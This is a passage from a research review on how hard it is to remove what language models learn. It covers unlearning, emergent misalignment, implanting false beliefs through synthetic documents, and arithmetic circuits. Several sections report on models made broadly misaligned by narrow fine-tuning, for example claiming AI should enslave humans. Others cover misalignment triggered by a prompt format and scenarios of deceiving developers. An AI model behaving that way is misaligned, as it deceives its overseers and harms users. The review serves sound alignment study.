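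Cheng and colleagues also compared their score with an earlier one, which rates a fact as hard to unlearn if small random changes to the weights hardly affect its probability. The correlation between the two scores was −0.27, so facts more robust to noise were, if anything, slightly easier to unlearn by the circuit-based score. This is another reason not to treat robustness to noise as a substitute for robustness to training.

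### Knowledge from pretraining and from fine-tuning

If more support makes knowledge harder to remove, what a model learned in pretraining should usually outlast what it learned in fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this in two models that handle both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers compared real people and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones they had taught the models by fine-tuning. With the same unlearning method and settings, accuracy on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. The gap was smaller when the researchers averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed very little and others ruined the model.

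Support, order and amount of training could each explain this. The real landmarks probably appeared far more often in the training data, and in more varied contexts, but the models learned the invented ones last. Fine-tuning may also have stored the invented landmarks differently. Chew and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Such changes may be easier to undo than changes to the whole network. A fair comparison would add invented landmarks to the pretraining data at several known frequencies.

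The paper also offers a theoretical argument. A developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge at no cost to the original model's abilities by going back to the original weights. For pretrained knowledge no such version exists, and under certain assumptions the loss of other knowledge is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where $\gamma$ is how far the score for the unwanted knowledge has to fall, and $K$ is the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The smallest movement that could remove the knowledge is therefore $\gamma/K$. The constant $\mu$ measures how much such movements harm other knowledge, and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how quickly a small movement could improve it. With $K = 1$, $\mu = 2$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, lowering the score by 0.5 costs at least 0.20, and lowering it by 1 costs at least 0.90.

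This formula has no separate term for frequency. Removing a frequent fact would do more harm to other knowledge if the fact started with a higher score, since $\gamma$ would then be larger, but that is the margin hypothesis. The argument also assumes that every change to the weights harms other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a model stored a rare fact mainly along directions of low curvature, removing it might do almost no harm.

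A single test can make unlearning look more complete than it is. After unlearning with a method called RMU, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a picture of the target fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the question named the target in words, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. RMU had stopped the model from connecting the picture to what it knew about the target, but had removed almost none of that knowledge.

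### Whether fine-tuned models spring back

Ji and colleagues' theorem derives what they call elasticity from the relative sizes of datasets. In one test of this idea, they fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saving a version after each third of the data. They then trained later versions on responses written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on responses written by later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier versions' responses. They conclude that models resist moving away from what they learned in pretraining.

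The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096 and may have a simpler explanation, because the two losses in each comparison come from different texts. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable responses, the loss on those responses would be lower even without any tendency for the model to return to its earlier state. The later version had also passed through the earlier version's state during training. The experiment didn't vary how often any pattern occurred in pretraining, so it provides little evidence about the effect of support.

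In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 favorable film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 unfavorable ones. Models trained on a larger number of favorable reviews wrote more favorable text at first, but they lost this tendency faster and ended up writing less favorable text than the others. The researchers saw the same pattern when they reversed safety training.

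They attribute the rapid change to the pull of pretraining, which would be strongest in the models that had moved furthest from it. But within fine-tuning, the result is evidence against the idea that more exposure makes a pattern harder to remove. If it did, the models with 10,000 favorable reviews should have taken the longest to change. They may have changed quickly partly because a model that is very confident in a favorable continuation has a high loss on an unfavorable one, so its first updates are large. A wide margin can thus protect a pattern from noise but also lead to larger updates when training opposes the pattern. Larger first updates wouldn't by themselves explain why those models ended up lower.

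The effect also grew with the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues repeated the test on versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and the versions with more pretraining changed faster at first and more slowly afterward. The order of the stages was fixed, and only the amount of pretraining differed. But more pretraining increases exposure to every pattern at once, and overtraining can make models more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. The slower change at the end might also mean only that little of the favorable tendency was left.

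### Behavior and values learned in pretraining

Patterns in behavior can also outlast later training that doesn't oppose them directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the content about AI systems. The researchers gave the models thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but useful one, such as deceiving its developers. A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 45% of cases. When about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate was 9%.

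The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on scenarios from textbooks for which the researchers had written no documents. The difference persisted after identical post-training on about four billion tokens of conversations and 270,000 comparisons between replies. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were then 34% and 9%.

Another comparison suggests that the timing of the supporting text mattered at least as much as the amount. Tice and colleagues also gave a finished base model a short extra round of training with about a tenth as many synthetic documents. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Roughly ten times as much text lowered the rate by only two percentage points, perhaps because the smaller amount came later.

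The post-training data may also have done little to weaken the pattern, because they dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the scenarios involved deception and power-seeking. The pattern's survival is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it would be if the training had targeted those behaviors.

One result, however, suggests that more support may sometimes make a pattern easier to remove. A model that had seen extra documents about AI systems behaving badly started out worse than the ordinary model, at 51%, but was better than it after post-training. Tice and colleagues propose that more exposure to a bad behavior may give a model a clearer internal representation of it, which later training can target more easily. But they trained each variant only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of this.

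*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar persistence in reward models, which score replies so that developers can train language models to give better ones. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model on people's preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love," while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom." The pretrained models' word probabilities already showed the same difference.

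The researchers then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with the same data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on more data narrowed it further, and about 100,000 preference pairs largely removed it. A model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after training on the same number of pairs. Public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

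The amount of later training clearly mattered, since more preference data reduced the difference. It is unknown whether support in pretraining mattered, because Christian and colleagues didn't count how often the pretraining data favored love or freedom. Gemma and Llama also differ in design and in other training. Most of the preference pairs presumably had nothing to do with choosing between such values, so the training may have pushed the models only weakly to change which one they favored.

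### Sequences seen only once

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found that some passages a model had seen only once did not soon disappear during later training. This suggests that later training doesn't steadily erase everything it doesn't reinforce. They studied Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two open models with many versions saved during training. They selected passages that occurred once, early in the data, and that a file compressor could not shrink much. They gave each version the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many edits would turn its continuation into the actual next 64 tokens.

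Over tens of thousands of further training steps, the average number of edits did not trend upward. Individual passages fluctuated, and some that seemed lost came back without the model seeing them again. The researchers called these latent memories. For example, a continuation might need more than 50 edits in one version of the model and fewer than ten in a later one.

They could also bring such passages back by adding a little random noise to the weights, trying 200 noise samples for each passage and keeping the best result. The same search didn't recover passages that the model had never memorized or had not yet seen, so luck alone doesn't explain the recoveries. Sampling 200 continuations from the model without added noise didn't reliably recover the memorized passages either. The memories were still in the weights, and the model also assigned the memorized passages a higher probability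 than the others.

This is evidence against any strict rule that patterns with little support in the training data are lost quickly, but it doesn't show that rare passages are usually robust. The models had not memorized the vast majority of these passages, and Duan and colleagues selected the latent memories because they returned. In the same models, most memorized text had occurred repeatedly. The best of 200 attempts can also show that a memory exists without showing that it would survive a typical disturbance.

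Some of the passages may also have had more support in the training data than their count suggests. The paper's examples include a blog's legal disclaimer and an automatic message from a chat channel for Ubuntu users. Both kinds of text tend to occur in many slightly different versions. The researchers excluded passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other text, but shorter overlaps could still have reinforced much of the wording.

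### Replacing what a model already knows

Teaching a model something false is another way to test the same question, because the new claim has to displace whatever the model knew before. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they generated 40,000 varied documents that presented it as true, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

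They measured what they call belief depth by checking whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. Most of the claims scored well. For example, a model trained to treat 450°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes also used that temperature when writing software for an oven. Models applied a claim to related questions better after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of a single description. When a claim appeared only in the prompt, the model usually abandoned it after another model argued against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept claims listed in its prompt made those claims more resistant to argument, but still less resistant than claims learned from documents.

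The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. These claims did not hold up well when the model was challenged, and its internal activity distinguished them from true statements. Every claim had the same number of documents, so the amount of new training doesn't explain the difference, but the existing knowledge each claim had to displace might. The true law of gravity appears in many explanations and worked problems, while few texts discuss whether a particular golfer turned down a new league.

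This fits the support hypothesis, but Slocum and colleagues grouped the claims by plausibility and didn't count how often the training data contradicted them. A model might also recover the correct law of gravity from related facts it has learned, such as the motion of the planets, even if its direct memory of the law were weak. And the challenges took place in conversation, without any damage to the weights. The gravity experiment does show that the model retained the old law. After fine-tuning on 40,000 documents that contradicted it, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

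## Comparing a general and a narrow solution to the same task

Frequent and rare facts come from different training examples, so they differ in more than breadth. Another design trains a model in two ways on the same fine-tuning examples, so that one version learns a general behavior and the other learns that behavior only for one subject.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) showed that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. This is called emergent misalignment, and fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports has a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) compared models that behaved badly in general with models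 that gave bad advice only about medicine.

### How a penalty produces the narrow solution

The researchers fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't confine the behavior to medicine. The model still gave misaligned answers to general questions when only a sixth of the data was bad. Those answers disappeared at a ratio of 1 bad example to 12 good ones, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

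What worked was a direct penalty on changes outside medicine:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{medical}}[-\log p_\theta(\text{bad answer})] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta, p_0)]$$

The first term rewards bad medical advice. In the second, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions $p_\theta$ have moved from the original model's predictions $p_0$ on advice about other subjects. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, the model looked narrow at first, but scaling up the learned weight changes made it misaligned in general, so the penalty had only hidden the general solution.

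The researchers made three such pairs of solutions. For one pair, they trained a single vector added to the model's internal activity. For the other two, they used low-rank adaptation with ranks of 1 and 32, where the rank limits how many independent directions the added weights can use. All three pairs acted on layer 24 of 48. The researchers then compared the pairs on three measures.

- **Efficiency** is how low a loss the solution reaches for a given size of weight change. The researchers scaled each solution to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed larger changes to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.
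- **Stability** is how slowly the same loss rises when noise disturbs the solution. It rose faster for the narrow solution in all three pairs.
- **Influence** is how much a weight change of a given size alters the model's predictions on pretraining text. The general solution altered them more.

For the stability test, the researchers replaced the learned weights $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

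where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. If $y$ has the same length as $x$, so does $x'$, and only its direction changes. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the new weights contain 80% of the learned solution.

Finally, the researchers took the narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The models returned to the general solution.

### What these measures say about robustness

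The stability result fits the support hypothesis if the general solution draws on a pattern with more support in pretraining. But the comparison didn't equalize margins. The general solution had a lower loss before any noise was added, so it may have been more stable only because it gave the bad answers a higher probability to begin with. One could check this by scaling the general solution down until its loss matched the narrow one's, then adding noise to both.

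The noise also affected only what fine-tuning had added and left the original weights intact. The test therefore measures how well each solution can use patterns from pretraining when the connection to them is imprecise, not how hard those patterns are to remove.

The return to the general solution is weaker evidence than it may appear. Without the penalty, the model was trained only to lower the loss on the medical examples, and the general solution did that better. When the researchers added the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, it eventually learned the narrow one, so each model moved toward the solution its current training favored. A test of removal would train models with each solution on good medical advice, or on unrelated text, and measure which solution lasted longer.

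A weight change can also have a large influence by making predictions worse, so influence isn't the same as support. In a 2025 talk on the work, Soligo acknowledged that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that this third one is hard to define, and that the team had not tested whether any of them predict how models generalize.

Another result suggests that the diversity of the training data affects which solution a model learns. A model could learn a narrow solution without the penalty if it trained repeatedly on very few examples, about four at rank 1 or 15 to 25 at rank 32. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. Still, the result resembles modular addition, where a network trained on too few different sums memorized them instead of using the rule.

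### Pretraining or simplicity

The general solution may be more stable because pretraining has already built a widely used direction for something like a reckless or malicious speaker. Such a direction would help predict novels, arguments and much else, and fine-tuning would only have to strengthen it. The solution's stability would then come from support in the pretraining data.

The other possibility is that "give bad advice" has a shorter description than "give bad advice if the question is medical." The narrow rule requires a check, and an imperfect check raises the loss. If the model assigns only a 95% probability to a question about protein powder being medical, and gives the other 5% to sensible advice, its loss on the bad answer rises by about 0.07 bits. If the check fails outright on one question in 100, leaving the bad answer with a probability of 1/1,000, the average loss rises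 by about 0.1 bits. Noise can damage the check as well as the advice. This explanation doesn't depend on how often anything occurred in pretraining.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a behavior that pretraining never linked across subjects. For example, they could train a model, with and without the penalty, to end its medical answers with an invented word. If the general version were again more stable, simplicity would be enough to explain the difference. They could also pretrain models from scratch and vary how often a behavior occurs across subjects, while keeping the check equally difficult. If the difference in stability grew with that frequency, pretraining would have to be part of the explanation.

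Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, came closest to the second test. They pretrained small models on artificial tasks, each with two acceptable kinds of answer, and arbitrarily labeled one kind misaligned. They then trained the models to give the other kind everywhere, before fine-tuning them on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. On the hardest task, raising the misaligned share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other domains, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining can evidently affect how far a behavior spreads, but the experiment didn't test whether broader solutions withstand noise better. The extra exposure may also simply have made the models more likely to give misaligned answers.

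Other evidence suggests that the direction exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave a 14-billion-weight model identical answers attributed to either a reckless or a cautious speaker and recorded the difference in its internal activity. The main directions of difference had an overlap score of 0.513 across four unrelated subjects, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random directions. When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of general misalignment was 0.0% instead of 27.7%. When random directions were removed, the rate was 27.5%.

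Blocking the general solution also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. If the narrow solution were an independent alternative, the model should have learned it instead. This suggests that even the narrow behavior depends on the shared directions, although narrow behavior was measured using the same alignment scores and so isn't independent evidence. Nadaf studied a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so the directions may not have come from pretraining.

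Nadaf also found that the loss rises unusually sharply when the weights move along related directions, with a total curvature about seven times that of random directions. This needn't conflict with the stability result, because Soligo and colleagues added noise at right angles to the solution. But Nadaf's finding is another case where a widely shared structure is sensitive to targeted damage.

The simplicity explanation does not easily explain why models sometimes learn a condition that their training data doesn't require. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models only on bad medical advice, always with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. Nothing in the data showed that the models should behave well without the tags. Yet they gave misaligned answers to general questions 12–23% of the time with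 the instruction and at most 1% without it. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where one model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the instruction and 16% without it.

An unconditional rule would also have fitted these examples, so models don't always learn such a rule when it fits. However, a fixed instruction may be easier to recognize than whether a question is medical. The misbehavior was also still broad whenever the instruction was present, so the models had learned a general solution that depended on the instruction, not one confined to medicine.

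### Whether the general solution survives further training

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) challenged the idea that emergent misalignment is robust. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not restore it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, much of the apparent effect disappeared, and the model could again move back and forth between good and bad behavior.

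This result concerns whether a solution survives further training, and it shows that the general solution can be reversed. It doesn't show whether a narrow solution would have been easier to reverse, because the researchers didn't train one. They also didn't test stability by adding noise to the weights. The artifact is unlikely to explain the return to the general solution in the medical experiment, because the medical examples stayed the same and only the penalty changed.

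A general solution may even be easier to remove than a narrow one. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples of almost any single task, on almost any single subject, brought general misalignment close to zero, regardless of which task had caused it. If one direction produces bad behavior in every context, training against it in one context also weakens it in the others.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe a narrow behavior that outlasted a broad one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models could then behave well on the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when prompted to use a format resembling the code examples. The support hypothesis would lead us to expect the broad behavior to last longer.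 But the conversations were more like the standard questions than like code, so they opposed the broad behavior more directly. A fair test would require training that opposed both behaviors equally.

The same researchers also obtained conditional behavior without a special penalty, by mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. With a coding-style instruction, the rate was 25%. Whether data mixing fails, as it did in the medical experiment, may therefore depend on the model or on how easily it can distinguish the good examples from the bad.

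Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (June 2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning rate schedule to look for a less harmful solution. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, and no schedule gave much better general behavior at a similar or lower training loss. The largest such advantage was about two to four points out of 100 on sets of 200 or more questions. Lower training loss generally went with more misalignment. This agrees with the efficiency result, but the study didn't measure the sharpness of the loss around the solutions, so it provides little evidence about their stability.

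The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterward. The behavior evidently depends partly on what the model had already learned, although that includes its instruction training as well as its pretraining.

### What counts as a general solution

The general solution may be less general than its name suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. The average rank correlation between a question's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those learned from bad medical advice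 and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Soligo and colleagues had reported similarities above 0.8 between different fine-tuned models. The general solution in their comparison may therefore apply broadly to requests for advice without being one universal tendency to misbehave.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, instead of measuring a single rate of misaligned answers. Across eight models, fine-tuning on incorrect mathematics produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions most studies use, yet deception rose by 31% of the maximum possible increase. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct.

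A narrow solution that scores 0% on a few general questions may thus have changed in ways those questions don't test, so the difference in breadth may be smaller than it looks. The efficiency and stability results come from the loss on the medical examples, so they don't depend on such scores. It is less certain whether they hold for other models. Average susceptibility in the benchmark ranged from 0.565 in one model to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, where the same kind of fine-tuning caused almost no general misalignment. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the added weights may have had less effect on that model because of its unusual architecture. Comparing general and narrow solutions in that model would help show whether the stability gap depends on the model's design as well as on what it learned in pretraining.

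## What open models show about frequency, arithmetic and counting

The curvature edit damaged arithmetic and counting in OLMo-2 7B. This is evidence against the support hypothesis only if each ability is a single broad pattern inside the model. The model might instead use a separate mechanism for each kind of sum, and each mechanism would then have only a small share of the support for arithmetic as a whole.

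### Frequent numbers and frequent facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, tested how well GPT-J adds and multiplies numbers below 100. GPT-J is an open model with six billion weights, and each prompt included a few solved examples. They counted how often each number occurs in the model's public training data, then compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth with accuracy on the least frequent tenth. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

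| Operation | Solved examples | Overall accuracy | Gap by frequency of one number | Gap by frequency of both numbers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5% | 69 | 84 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 25.4% | 64 | 76 |
| Addition | 2 | 80.6% | 29 | 32 |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9% | 18 | 25 |

A general rule for addition should work as well for 87 as for 20. Lack of exposure probably doesn't explain the gap, since even the rare numbers in this test occur millions of times. The model also hadn't simply memorized the problems it got right, because accuracy still rose with frequency when the researchers left out numbers that often occur together.

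But frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by any method. Comparing 23 and 24 is fairer because they are close in size. GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24, the more frequent of the two.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. A model can have large gaps in accuracy only if it makes many mistakes, and newer models score nearly perfectly on tests of grade-school mathematics. Frequency may still affect how strongly they prefer their answers over the alternatives, but accuracy on small sums would no longer reveal it.

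Frequency also affects the form in which a network holds facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they tried to replace much of the model's computation with one linear formula:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

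Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the model's internal representation of the subject, such as France, and $\mathbf{o}$ is its representation of the answer, Paris. The matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for every country. If one formula works for all of them, the model handles the relation as a shared pattern rather than a list of separate facts.

To test each formula, the researchers used it to calculate how to alter one subject's representation so that the model would give another subject's answer. The success rate correlated (0.82) with how often the subjects and answers occurred together in the training data. On average, it exceeded 90% once they had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter how early in training a relation reached its model's number.

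A model can produce correct facts without representing them in this shared form. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the alterations worked in only 44% of cases.

The researchers could also use the quality of the formula to estimate how often an answer, such as "The Beatles", occurred in the training data. These estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, while estimates based on the model's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer were barely better than guessing the average. Frequency therefore seems to change how a network stores a fact as well as how confident the network is, and the support hypothesis needs such a difference in storage. But the researchers didn't damage the models, so they didn't test whether the shared form is sturdier. It could even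 be a weakness, if one disturbance to it affects every country.

### Which documents help a model calculate

Arithmetic may draw on the training data more broadly than facts do. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which documents had the most influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The influence of a document $x$ is an estimate of how much the log-probability of an answer, $f$, would rise if the document had counted slightly more in training:

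$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

$L(x)$ is the loss on the document and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. A document has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also improves the answer. Directions with low curvature count for more, because the rest of the training data constrain the weights less in those directions.

The researchers ranked five million documents, a small sample of the pretraining data, by influence for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

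In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced the answer to one math problem also tended to influence answers to problems of the same type with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. For problems about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents often included formulas or code for calculating slopes. We would expect this if the model had learned a procedure from many documents, and such a procedure would be a broad pattern.

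A model could have a broad procedure for solving problems but a collection of narrower ones for the sums within it. Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole written solution, which for a problem such as (7 − 4) × 7 consists mostly of setting out the steps, so their findings may not apply to the sums. The edited OLMo-2 could still set out the steps of the sheep problem but got the final sum wrong.

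Some evidence suggests that the Cohere models didn't look up the sums either. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents were not among the 500 most influential. The sample covered only a fraction of the training data, though, so it could have missed a few highly influential documents.

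### How a model might work out 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated this more directly by looking inside four open models, including GPT-J and Llama3-8B. They copied internal activity from one problem into another, one component at a time, and recorded which components changed the answer.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation together at the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each position separately, then build up the answer from about layer 16 of 32 onward. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, are needed for this. (A neuron here is a single unit of a feed-forward block.)

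Most of these neurons respond to a simple feature of the problem. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all results between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results ending in 8, and a third for results between 140 and 165. Only 158 gets a boost from all three, so it gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

Such a neuron falls between a memorized sum and a general rule. Among subtractions of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 with results of zero or more, about 5% have a result between 150 and 180. So the neuron has far more support than a single sum, but only a small share of the support for subtraction as a whole. Arithmetic as a whole is even less of a single pattern, since about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the others.

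The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to some heuristic, but their test was fairly loose. It required a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and the problems that fit the heuristic.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a more unified mechanism, in which models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles around as it rises, and add by rotation. The circles are like dials. On a dial with ten marks, 226 is at 6, and subtracting 68 turns it back eight marks, past zero, to 8. On a dial with 100 marks, 226 is at 26, and turning it back 68 marks gives 58. The height along the helix gives the rough size of the result, which is enough to choose 158 over 58 or 258.

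If models calculate this way, every sum uses the same dials, and all the arithmetic in the training data supports the computation. It could still be fragile, because each mark on the ten-mark dial covers 36 degrees, and an error of more than 18 degrees makes the last digit wrong. An error on the 100-mark dial could change the tens digit and leave the last digit right. That could be why the edited OLMo-2 answered 220 instead of 260, but losing a few heuristic neurons could also have caused that mistake.

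The two accounts also overlap, since a neuron that favors results ending in 8 is in effect responding to a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic features part of a more complex mechanism. The evidence so far suggests that arithmetic in these models uses some parts that many sums share and others that serve only a limited range. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may calculate differently.

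In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that arithmetic in language models is more fragmented. They trained two open models on up to 64,800 multiplications of numbers with three to five digits, then scored each digit of the answers separately. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy on the middle digits of the longest answers fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

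Deng and colleagues explain this by how many digits of the question each digit of the answer depends on. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on the 7 and the 8, and is 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. The leading digits of the two numbers usually come close to determining the first digit of the answer. A middle digit depends on several products and on what carries over from them. They conclude that the models learn a series of shortcuts, from simple to complex, rather than the algorithm for multiplication.

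The middle digits would also be hardest for a model that was learning the algorithm, so the pattern of errors doesn't prove this. It does show that exposure count alone can explain little. Every training example contained a last digit and middle digits, so the models practiced both equally, yet they mastered only the last digit.

The OLMo-2 edit may also have damaged arithmetic so much partly because of which layers it changed. It altered the feed-forward blocks of layers 23 to 25 out of 32. If OLMo-2 is organized like Llama3-8B, these are among the layers that build up the answer to a sum. Editing them would then have harmed arithmetic regardless of how much of the training data involved it.

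### Why different models represent numbers alike

Periodic number features appear in very different kinds of model, which might make them seem hard to remove. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token before any other processing. They treated the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 as a signal and measured how strongly it repeats at each period. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of model they tested, from current language models to older, simple word embeddings.

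The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often. The peaks therefore don't show that a model has learned anything about arithmetic. Fu and colleagues also proved that a peak at period 10 is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear classifier to read off a number's last digit.

A simple example based on their proof shows why. Write a number as $10m + r$, where $r$ is its last digit, and represent it by the single value $Ar + Bm$. The peak at period 10 depends only on $A$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.01$, the numbers 47 and 57 become 7.04 and 7.05, so numbers with the same last digit lie close together. Raising $B$ to 3.3 leaves the peak just as high, but 47 becomes 20.2 and falls between 60 (19.8) and 61 (20.8).

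The researchers then trained models with about 300 million weights on ten billion tokens of text and tested how readable the last digit was, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A transformer, the standard design for language models, scored 85. An LSTM, an older design, scored close to zero, although its peak was higher.

Changing the text had an equally large effect. When the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number is, the transformer's peaks remained but its score fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between texts, it scored 29. When each text contained at most one number, it scored 45. In the first two cases, numbers appeared about as often as in the original text but no longer fit their surroundings. A useful representation evidently requires contexts that help predict the number.

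Even models trained only on addition don't always develop the same representation. Models that learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, all developed the periodic structure. When every number fit into a single token, the result depended on the training algorithm and the random starting point, and one run never learned to add pairs of numbers it hadn't seen in training.

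Different models develop these features because they train on similar text split into similar tokens, but that doesn't explain how well the features withstand damage. Fu and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, and both kinds of eye are easy to injure.

### How far models can count

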